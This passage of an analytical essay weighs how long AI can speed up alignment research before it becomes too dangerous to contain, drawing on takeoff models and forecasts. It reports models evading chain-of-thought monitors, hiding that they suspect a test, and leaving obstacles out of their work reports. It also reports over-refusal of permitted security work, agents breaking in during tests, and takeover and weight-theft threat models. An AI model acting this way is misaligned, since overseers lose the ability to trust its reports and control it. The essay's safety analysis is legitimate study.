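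A better argument is that a model can be rated Critical and still be below the upper edge of the window, because the official thresholds measure ability and leave out countermeasures. Hacking alone may also not be enough for a takeover. Christiano also considers politics and persuasion, robots and drones, and new weapons when he discusses how AI might win a conflict with people.

However, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its chain of thought in some tests, and shows more signs of recognizing when it is being tested. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to soon have little value where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors that also see the model's actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Early versions of GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol were also easier to trick into breaking their rules, so OpenAI made the models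 refuse more requests. Infobae reports that both are now less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work. The added refusals could also hinder alignment researchers, because testing whether a model can escape its controls looks a lot like hacking.

When they report on their work, both models are also more likely to leave out obstacles they ran into. This is a minor fault in an assistant whose work people can check, but a serious one in a researcher. If an agent doesn't mention that half of its training runs crashed, its results may look much more reliable than they are.

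The two readings are partly about different kinds of research. In August 2026, a model that Anthropic had released before Astra became Critical could already find good fixes for well-measured alignment failures. For that work, the order looks acceptable and people can probably use the window now. For conceptual research, the order is unfavourable so far, and a window can exist only if countermeasures stay ahead of AI's hacking skills until AI's research judgement catches up.

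### Why hacking came before research judgement

The most likely explanation is that success at hacking is easy to check. To solve a task in ExploitGym, a model has to retrieve a code that the target system has just generated. The scoring program immediately checks whether the model has the code, and another AI checks that the model got it in the intended way. Developers can create many such tasks, let a model attempt each one repeatedly, and train it to do more of whatever worked. They can do the same for programming, where software either passes its tests or fails them.

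A clear signal of success also makes an unreliable model much more useful. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step break-in in 20% of its attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has an 89% chance of at least one success, and will know which one it was. If an AI proposes ten research directions, each with a 20% chance of being good, at least one is probably good, but a researcher who can't tell them apart still has only a 20% chance of picking a good one. A model can therefore be dangerous at hacking with a success rate that is too low for its research advice to be trusted.

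This comparison slightly overstates the difficulty of research, because good researchers can usually rule out some bad ideas. It also slightly understates the difficulty of attacks, since a failed attempt on a real network might alert the defenders. AISI's simulation had no defenders, so we can infer little from its success rates about how many attempts a real attacker would get.

Commercial demand might also explain the order. Customers pay for AI that writes good software, and an AI that understands software well enough to fix its flaws can also exploit them. After testing GPT-5.5, AISI warned that hacking skill now seems to be a by-product of general progress in reasoning and autonomy, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. If demand is the main cause, AI might get better at conceptual research quickly once companies invest in it, but if the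 main cause is the lack of a good way to score that research, investment will help much less until someone finds one.

OpenAI's models reached High in biology seven months before they reached High in cybersecurity, even though laboratory experiments are slow. This is consistent with the explanation, because the High level for biology concerns helping a novice with a known pathogen. The model doesn't have to discover anything to do that. It largely has to explain what experts already know, much of which it can learn from text. The Critical level involves a new pathogen, where neither the model nor the expert can look up the answer, and no OpenAI model has reached it.

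Persuasion is another dangerous skill with a weak signal, since it can take a long time to learn whether someone has really changed their mind. Mowshowitz writes that AI does not seem to have become much more persuasive in 2026, especially compared with its progress elsewhere. He suggests that models have already learned the simple techniques and would need a leap to get beyond them, and that companies are trying not to make their models more persuasive.

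If the explanation is right, the remaining dangers may not lag far behind research judgement. Designing a new pathogen is open-ended research that offers few clear signals and requires many choices between uncertain ideas. An AI that became good at making such choices in alignment research might become good at making them in biology at about the same time. AI would then have become capable of hacking before it had the judgement that alignment research needs, and it would become able to create novel weapons at about the same time as it gained that judgement.

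## How takeoff speed sets the length of the window

If countermeasures have to hold until AI's research judgement catches up, it matters how long that takes. One way to estimate the length is to count how many times AI's time horizon has to double between the window's lower and upper edges. If the upper edge is *F* times the lower edge and each doubling takes *d* months, the window lasts *d* × log₂ *F* months.

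Suppose AI starts to speed up alignment research substantially at a time horizon of 16 hours and becomes too dangerous to contain at 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The time horizon would grow 64-fold between these thresholds, which is six doublings. The thresholds are illustrative, because nobody knows where the real ones are. The table shows how long the window would last if the time horizon doubled every seven months (METR's long-run rate), every four months, or at a rate that changes along the way. It also shows the results for a window of twelve doublings.

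| Time per doubling | Six doublings | Twelve doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Always seven months | 42 months | 84 months |
| Always four months | 24 months | 48 months |
| Four months at first, then 20% longer each time | 40 months | 158 months |
| Four months at first, then 20% shorter each time | 15 months | 19 months |

When doublings keep getting shorter, raising the window's upper edge gains little time. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each one after it is 20% shorter than the last, the window can never exceed 20 months, because 4 + 3.2 + 2.56 and so on adds up to 20. Extending the six-doubling window by one doubling at the upper edge would add only about a month. Making AI useful for alignment one doubling sooner would add five months if progress was already speeding up by then, but the AI in those months would be much weaker.

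### How much AI help shortens the crossing

Tom Davidson made a similar calculation in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He used effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. He guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value, though anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible to him. If effective compute grew about threefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years.

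That first estimate left out help from AI. When Davidson modelled human investment more carefully and added some bottlenecks, the crossing took about 12 years. Letting AI automate more of the research as it improved cut this to five years. He then varied the assumptions and got a median of about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years.

Davidson's start and end points differ from the edges of the window. At the start point, AI can do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, but it may or may not be good at alignment research. Davidson says his model can't predict when AI will become superhuman at deception. But he thinks AI at the end point could very likely disempower humanity if it wanted to, so misaligned AI would probably become catastrophically dangerous before then. His best guess was that superintelligence would follow the end point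 in less than a year.

### The software feedback loop

Chip factories take time to build, but a better algorithm can get more out of existing chips. If AI finds such an algorithm, the improved AI can find the next one sooner. This is the software feedback loop. Researchers find the easy improvements first, which works against this loop.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a simple example to show when progress would speed up and when it would slow down. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows down. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and progress speeds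 up. Mathematically, the number of researchers in the second case would become infinite after eight months, though physical limits would stop the growth before then.

Each doubling of software also doubles the number of researchers, so doublings get faster if each needs less than twice as much research as the last, and slower if each needs more. Forethought describes the returns to research with a number *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, doublings always take the same time. If *r* is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, and if *r* is 3, each is 37% shorter.

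Forethought thinks *r* is probably above 1. It relies most on an estimate for image recognition, where the most likely value is 1.4 and the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. A value of 1.4 makes each doubling 18% shorter than the last, which is close to the 20% in the table. Estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These estimates come from a period when people did the research, and they measure effort by the number of researchers. Researchers also had more computing power each year, so some of the progress attributed to them may have come from extra chips.

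*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts computing power as part of research effort. Among the estimates it collects, staff numbers at leading AI companies grow two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips grows 3.3-fold. If a third of research spending goes to staff and the rest to computing power, total effort grows about threefold a year. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary more. If their efficiency also triples each year, *r* is about 1, and if it grows tenfold, *r* is about 2. So existing measurements don't show whether the loop would speed up or fade, even if AI did all the research.

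The loop could also fade for lack of chips, because AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If AI labour contributes a third of research effort and experiments contribute two-thirds, doubling the AI labour without adding chips raises total effort by only 26%. In that case, *r* would have to be above 3 for progress to speed up.

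Forethought replies that better algorithms also let experiments use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train each new generation of models, a process that can take months. This reply is good if small experiments show what will work in the largest models, but much weaker if researchers have to test each idea at nearly full scale, because companies tend to use greater efficiency to train bigger models.

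Progress might speed up for a while and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues think such growth spurts are likely, because AI will probably help with some parts of building models much more than others. For example, if software uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double that. Further progress then depends on parts that AI may be worse at improving, such as the basic design of the model.

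A feedback loop that slows down can still use up the window. In one of Forethought's examples, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes longer, but software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. The sixth doubling would come after about 14 months. If each doubling in software also doubled the time horizon, this would be slightly faster than the accelerating case in the table, where the first doubling takes four months. So the initial speed can matter as much as whether progress later speeds up or slows down.

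### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They roughly calculate that this would happen if a one-point gain on Epoch's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. They therefore think AI progress has not yet become self-sustaining, but they see ample evidence that the figure is rising.

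A feedback loop with 60% of the strength needed for an explosion can still shorten the window a great deal. In a model of this kind, an improvement in AI leads to a further improvement 60% as large, which leads to another 36% as large as the first, and so on. If staff and chips keep growing steadily, progress eventually becomes 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the loop.

Developers may not notice when the self-improvement loop passes the tipping point. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that the loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can also be fast without self-amplification. Suppose each doubling of AI time horizons takes 5% less time than the last, starting from four months. After three doublings, or almost a year, the next would still take about 3.4 months. Uncertainty in the measurements could easily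 hide a change that small.

The 15% and 9% figures are uncertain. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% also depends on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which may be wrong. If engineers overestimate AI's help, 9% overstates the loop's strength. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such staff surveys. METR also criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it.

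More direct evidence is hard to find. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later. But as Anthropic points out, public benchmarks can't measure how much AI is speeding up AI development.

Researchers are using AI much more. A chart from OpenAI, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog (Willison, 2026), shows that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Willison's best guess is that the steep rise began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. But higher spending doesn't necessarily mean faster research, since the money could go to experiments that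 lead nowhere.

METR tested AI's contribution more directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a project whose contributors try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated, very roughly, that each 1% gain took people 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to improve a version from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found the easier improvements, and it predates GPT-6.2 Astra, which did far better than earlier models on a similar OpenAI test.

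### Fewer months with more AI labour

A fast takeoff leaves fewer months for alignment research, but it brings more capable AI sooner, so researchers could get more done each month. By the formula *w* × *a*/*c*, the faster work fully makes up for the lost time if AI speeds up alignment research as much as capabilities research. It doesn't if takeoff is fast because a company has moved its chips and AI agents into capabilities research, since alignment researchers then have less time and no extra help.

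Accelerating progress also shortens the window most near its end, when AI is most useful. In the table's two cases where the first doubling takes four months, the last doubling before the upper edge also takes four months if progress is steady, but only 1.3 months if it accelerates. If the amount of AI labour available for alignment doubles whenever the time horizon does, the accelerating window lasts 61% as long as the steady one but provides only 42% as much AI labour. To make up for this, the developer would have to give alignment about 2.4 times as large a share of its AI labour, for example 24% instead of 10%.

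Extra AI labour is most useful for short, cheap experiments with a clear score, like those in Chen and colleagues' study. A company could run thousands of them at once, so a shorter window would do little harm to that kind of research.

A shorter window would do much more harm to research in which each experiment depends on the last. Suppose researchers have to watch agents work for three months to see whether a new kind of misbehaviour appears, and can only design the next experiment once they have the result. They could complete eight rounds in a 24-month window, four in a window of just under 15 months, and none in a ten-week window. More AI agents could run different experiments in parallel, or look for earlier signs of the misbehaviour, but they couldn't speed up an experiment that needs the full three months.

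Chips may also limit how much the extra labour can do. If the supply of chips keeps doubling every seven months, it grows about 11-fold in 24 months, fourfold in 15 months, and by a quarter in ten weeks. A takeoff driven by better software could therefore leave huge numbers of AI researchers competing for about the same number of chips. More efficient algorithms would ease the shortage for both alignment experiments and capabilities research, but only if the company shared the chips between them.

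People's own work hardly speeds up. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become the constraint as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that ten thousand AI agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, would produce around a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time would read about 100 million words a day, or roughly one word for every 10,000 tokens. If the number of agents grew in line with the supply of chips, the ratio would fall to about one in a million four years later.

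This estimate overstates the difficulty of the task, because nobody needs to read every failed attempt. The head of a laboratory doesn't read all her staff's notebooks, because she can rely on her staff to tell her what matters. But people overseeing AI agents would have to rely on other AI systems to choose and summarise what they read. Lermen points out that this requires an overseer that is already reliable and aligned, which is one of the things alignment research is trying to produce. He also expects people to stop double-checking once the first few rounds of results prove correct.

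A fast takeoff could increase the amount of alignment research while leaving people time to check less of it. That may be acceptable for results that a program can score. But when people have to judge whether a model is safe, how many months they have may matter more than how many AIs are doing research.

### The race between capability and safety

Carlsmith describes the problem as two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI does the research that makes the next AI more capable. In the other, more capable AI helps with safety, including alignment research, judging risk and getting developers to coordinate, which raises the level of AI capability that people can handle.

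In the calculation at the start of this section, the upper edge stays fixed. If safety work instead raises it by one doubling every *s* months while AI's time horizon doubles every *d* months, a gap of *n* doublings lasts *n*/(1/*d* − 1/*s*) months. For example, with a gap of six doublings, a time horizon that doubles every four months, and an upper edge that doubles every 12 months, the window lasts 36 months instead of 24. If the upper edge rises as fast as the time horizon, the window never closes.

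The same safety work adds much less time to the window in a fast takeoff. If AI's ability doubles every two months and safety work still doubles the upper edge every 12 months, the window lasts 14.4 months, compared with 12 if the edge stayed fixed. The work therefore adds 2.4 months, whereas it added a year in the slower takeoff. To lengthen the window by the same proportion, safety work would also have to become twice as fast.

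Lermen doubts that safety would keep up with capabilities. He thinks capability research is easier to automate because it is easier to score and a model can't fake a high score, whereas it can fake good behaviour if it recognises a test. Claude Mythos Preview said it might be in a test in only about 1% of test transcripts, but researchers who examined its internal activity found signs that it suspected this in 29%.

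Lermen is probably right about the average, but there are exceptions in both directions. Some alignment failures have good benchmarks, and agents have already found ways to reduce them. Capability research also needs judgement, and Cunningham and colleagues list AI's lack of research "taste" as one thing that could slow the loop. They consider it plausible that progress will speed up only on tasks where success is easy to check, such as coding, much of mathematics and improving algorithms. That would be a problem for alignment, because hacking skill would probably improve faster too while conceptual research lagged.

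The share of effort that developers must devote to safety may also change as AI improves. Cotton-Barratt expects it to be fairly low at first, because AI about as smart as people has few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, and to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He expects it to fall after that, as researchers and AI systems work out general methods for building safe AI and agree more on which approaches are dangerous.

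He puts the peak in the middle partly because automation could be most uneven there. Until AI matches people, every field still progresses at roughly human speed, so no field can get too far ahead. Strong superintelligence could probably automate any field, so progress would depend on where people chose to use it. In between, AI might be superhuman at capabilities research and still mediocre at safety research. He says he isn't very confident in this picture.

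Cotton-Barratt wrote before the attacks of 2026, which make the early period look less safe than he suggested. He thought an AI system of roughly human ability could not easily use hacking to set itself up as an independent AI developer. This may still be true, but agents that are much worse than people at open-ended research have already broken into outside companies during tests. The expected fall in risk is also uncertain, because it assumes people get through the peak in risk with AI they can trust to do the later work.

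If the peak is where he puts it, much of the peak probably lies beyond the window's upper edge. Research done inside the window would then have to apply to AI more capable than any that people had safely studied. A fast takeoff makes this harder because it leaves the least time to study the models just below the upper edge, which are the best available evidence about more capable ones.

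## Forecasts of when the window opens and closes

Almost all forecasters date milestones rather than the window itself. These milestones include an AI that could replace a company's programmers and one that could overthrow a government, and each only roughly matches the window's opening or closing. Some forecasters also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

Several forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026, mainly because of one investigation. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's work. Their main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers attribute most of the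 acceleration to AI. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders can't check how they reached that view.

### When AI becomes useful enough

One proxy for when the window opens is the arrival of the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

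In August the AI Futures Project published a simple way to calculate when an automated coder will arrive. The method assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate, where *u* is how many times faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that *u* was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would need *u* to reach 20. So *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If *u* was only 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

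The window opens at different times for different kinds of alignment research, so the arrival of the automated coder would be a poor marker of its opening. Agents were already finding good fixes for well-measured failures in August 2026, before the automated coder had arrived. The window may open later for research that requires deciding what to measure, because an AI that writes excellent software may still be unable to do that.

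In November the project focused on a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define it roughly as AI that a company would rather have, without any human researchers, than the world's best human researchers without any AI. They all now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows progress. Mowshowitz notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median had been about 2030.

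They reached this view by extrapolating several trends. Their main model, restricted to runs that match METR's result, gives February 2027. Extending recent progress in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending the growth in staff-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. Several of these methods depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

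A superhuman AI researcher is a better match for the edge of the window that matters to conceptual work, but it could still be skilled mainly at research with verifiable answers. Such an AI might automate capabilities research while remaining unreliable at judging whether a model is safe. In August Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research that put Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans in research taste, but the tasks had verifiable answers.

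The wording of OpenAI's milestone is the closest match to the window's lower edge. By March 2028, the company wants to have an automated AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment. This is a target rather than a forecast. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it an internal goal and admitted that the company might fail completely, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

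Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) reports that some tentative extrapolations in a September 2026 paper suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The paper is by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Hobbhahn expects an AI's ideas to match a top researcher's once it can do months-long projects. But project length alone doesn't show whether an AI has reached that level, since a months-long project with a clear score needs much less judgement than an open-ended one.

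By one definition, the window may already have opened inside Anthropic. Greenblatt and Larsen's initial transformative AI speeds up the labour in AI research more than threefold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on its investigation, estimates the current figure at Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

- AI progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If progress has doubled because of algorithms alone, the algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
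- Better algorithms come from labour and from experiments. If the two contribute equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, which is four to nine times.
- Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so keeping up the pace takes even more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold.

Anthropic staff who use the company's best internal model report a similar speed-up, about twelvefold on average. Under the roadmap's rule of thumb, a tenfold speed-up would make safety research about four times faster (10 to the power of 0.6). Cotra stresses that her estimate is very uncertain, and staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. The gain comes from models that Anthropic has not released, so the window might open for the company's alignment researchers months before it opens for anyone else.

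### When AI becomes too dangerous

Christiano gave the most prominent warning about the window closing in his Hinton Lectures in November 2026. He sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that even the US president could do no more to stop them than an ordinary person could to stop the US military. In his second lecture, he gave a range of six to 18 months for the nearer-term risk, instead of six to 12 (BetaKit, 2026).

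Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, an interview from the same month, gives a figure closer to the upper edge. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Like Carlsmith's definition of the sweet spot, his estimate is about what AI could do, not whether it would do it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports a lower figure for an actual takeover, as expected, since an AI able to take over might not try.

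Christiano bases his argument for such early dates partly on AI's progress in mathematics. He thinks AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and that machine learning could see something similar. He concedes that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts far more investment. The comparison works best for research that people can check, as mathematicians can check a proof. It is weaker evidence that AI will soon be able to overthrow a government, because that also requires skills that nobody can practise with automatic scoring.

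The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a milestone it calls top-expert-dominating AI. In November its forecasters put the chance of reaching this before 2028 at 35% to 65%. By Davidson's reasoning about such AI, the danger of misalignment probably closes the window no later than this milestone.

Clark forecasts something slightly different, an AI that builds its own successor without human involvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026) reports that in May he gave this about a 30% chance of happening by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. This would not itself be a catastrophe, but people would no longer be needed in the software feedback loop, and the window could close soon afterwards.

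Many people who worry about AI takeover think these dates are too early. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a consensus in that community that the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down.

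### Slower forecasts

In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The later date is a poor guide to when the window will close, partly because the criteria for that system include skill with robots, which a dangerous AI might not need.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, and its median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, expects it in 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the experts think is 80% likely, so they see roughly a 40% chance of it by 2050. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that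 excelled at hacking, weapons design and persuasion but was mediocre at legal work would not qualify, so the window could close long before these dates even if they are right.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If he is right, progress with current methods might stall inside the window, and AI could keep helping with alignment experiments for years without becoming impossible to contain.

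In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam bases his doubts on data from inside OpenAI and Google about how AI performs at work. He finds that real research tasks are far messier than benchmark tasks, and that the ones AI can complete are much shorter than the benchmark tasks it can complete. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

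Naam thinks the gap between forecasts and real work is widening every month. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also finds that AI's time horizon is shorter on AI companies' internal tasks than on METR's, but only by a factor of two or three, and it finds no sign that the gap is growing rapidly. A constant gap would delay the forecast dates by one or two doublings, perhaps four to eight months at recent rates, while a widening gap could delay them by years. OpenAI's data can't easily show whether the gap is widening, because the tasks its staff delegate may also be getting harder.

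| Edge | Forecaster | Milestone | Date or chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (median) | Left unclear |
| Lower | Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 (median) | Left unclear |
| Lower | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lower | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, not a forecast |
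| Lower | Hinton, Bengio and others, September 2026 | Research projects lasting months | Mid-2028 | Tentative extrapolation |
| Upper | Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | Nobody slows down |
| Upper | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Upper | Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor without people | 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 | None reported |
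| Upper | Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None reported |
| Upper | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100 |

### How much time the forecasts leave

The AI Futures Project is the only forecaster covered here that dates reasonable proxies for both the opening and the closing of the window, and the gap between its dates has changed a lot. *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario, went from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, a gap of at most a year. By early 2026 the project expected automated coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, a gap of two to four years. In November, one of its methods put the superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, and top-expert-dominating AI had about an even chance of arriving by the end of that year, which would make the gap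 three to six months.

These gaps are rough, and they don't all use the same milestones. Halstead's August forecast allowed for anything from under six months to more than a decade between automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI. He started from the project's model of that gap and adjusted it for things the model left out. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months. He also capped the time at two, five or ten years, or not at all, with equal probability.

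A forecaster can estimate how long the window lasts more accurately than when it opens or closes, because faster progress makes both dates earlier. Suppose each date has a standard error of 12 months. The standard error of the window's length is about 17 months if the errors are independent, but only about five if their correlation is 0.9. An estimate that the window lasts three to six months could therefore be roughly right even if both dates are off by a year.

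The other forecasts allow only cruder comparisons. Metaculus's two dates are 50 months apart, but neither milestone concerns research. Clark's figures imply a median some time in 2028. AI would be completing months-long projects at about the same time if the September paper's extrapolations hold, which would leave little or no gap.

Christiano does not say when the window opens. If it is already open and the chance of superintelligence stays at one in three every year, the window has an even chance of closing by about August 2028 and a 70% chance of closing within three years. He expects progress to speed up, which would bring those dates closer.

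These gaps all apply to the most demanding research. People can already use AI for experiments that have a good measure of success, so the window for that work would last from now until the upper edge, perhaps a year or more even on the November forecasts. For conceptual work, a gap of three to six months would leave time for only one or two of the three-month experiments described earlier.

### How earlier forecasts fared

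In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the pace their scenario had predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and the project's August update gave 70% to 90%. Some predictions missed for reasons other than pace. For example, the scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently did not happen.

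Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline in *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing, but faster than their medians by the time they published it. AI progress slower than the scenario therefore doesn't mean that their forecasts were too early.

A critic quoted by Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data centre construction. The authors' own estimate put AI's contribution to research at only 17% of what they had predicted. Someone replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's. The objection was a good one because AI's contribution to research matters most for takeoff. But if METR is right, AI now speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, which puts the company five months ahead of the scenario on a closely related measure. Either AI's contribution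 grew extraordinarily fast in 2026 or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong.

Forecasters who follow AI closely have recently tended to underestimate it. In August, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the project inferred in November. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Greenblatt also expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it was about 20 times as long.

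Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 may have been too early. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt explained why he thought it was unlikely to come true. With a few months left, people still direct the company's research.

Forecasters who expect slower progress have a poor record of predicting benchmark results. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to expect AGI before 2050, but only a modest one if Naam is right that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work.

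The forecast errors are large compared with the length of the window. The November forecasts leave three to six months for the most demanding research, but Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved about three years in a single update, which is at least six times as long. A developer that waited for a forecast date before preparing to use AI for that research could easily miss the whole period.

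## Whether misuse, misalignment or structural disruption ends the window first

Most forecasts of when the window closes are about an AI that could overthrow a government. People could lose AI's help with alignment research well before that. After a terrorist attack, a company might withdraw its best model from the public while its own researchers continued to use it. An AI with hidden aims might keep producing research that nobody could rely on. Or a government might stop the work even though the AI was behaving well.

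In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind divide these risks into misuse, misalignment, structural risks and mistakes. They call a risk structural if changing one person's behaviour or fixing one AI would not have prevented the harm. They expect testing and other ordinary safety engineering to make severe mistakes much less likely than severe misuse or misalignment.

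These categories overlap. A misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One kind of harm can also lead to another. A biological attack would be misuse, but if a government banned advanced AI in response, that political decision would end the window.

### Misuse and the loss of public access

A company can keep a dangerous model from the public and still use it for research. Anthropic already restricts the use of its best model in biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use the guarded version, Fable 5.2, but organisations have to apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2.

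Outsiders can lose a lot under such a system. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed its safeguards so that they diverted about 85% fewer biology requests from Fable 5 to another model. The safeguards still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so biologists could not use Fable 5 for some professional research.

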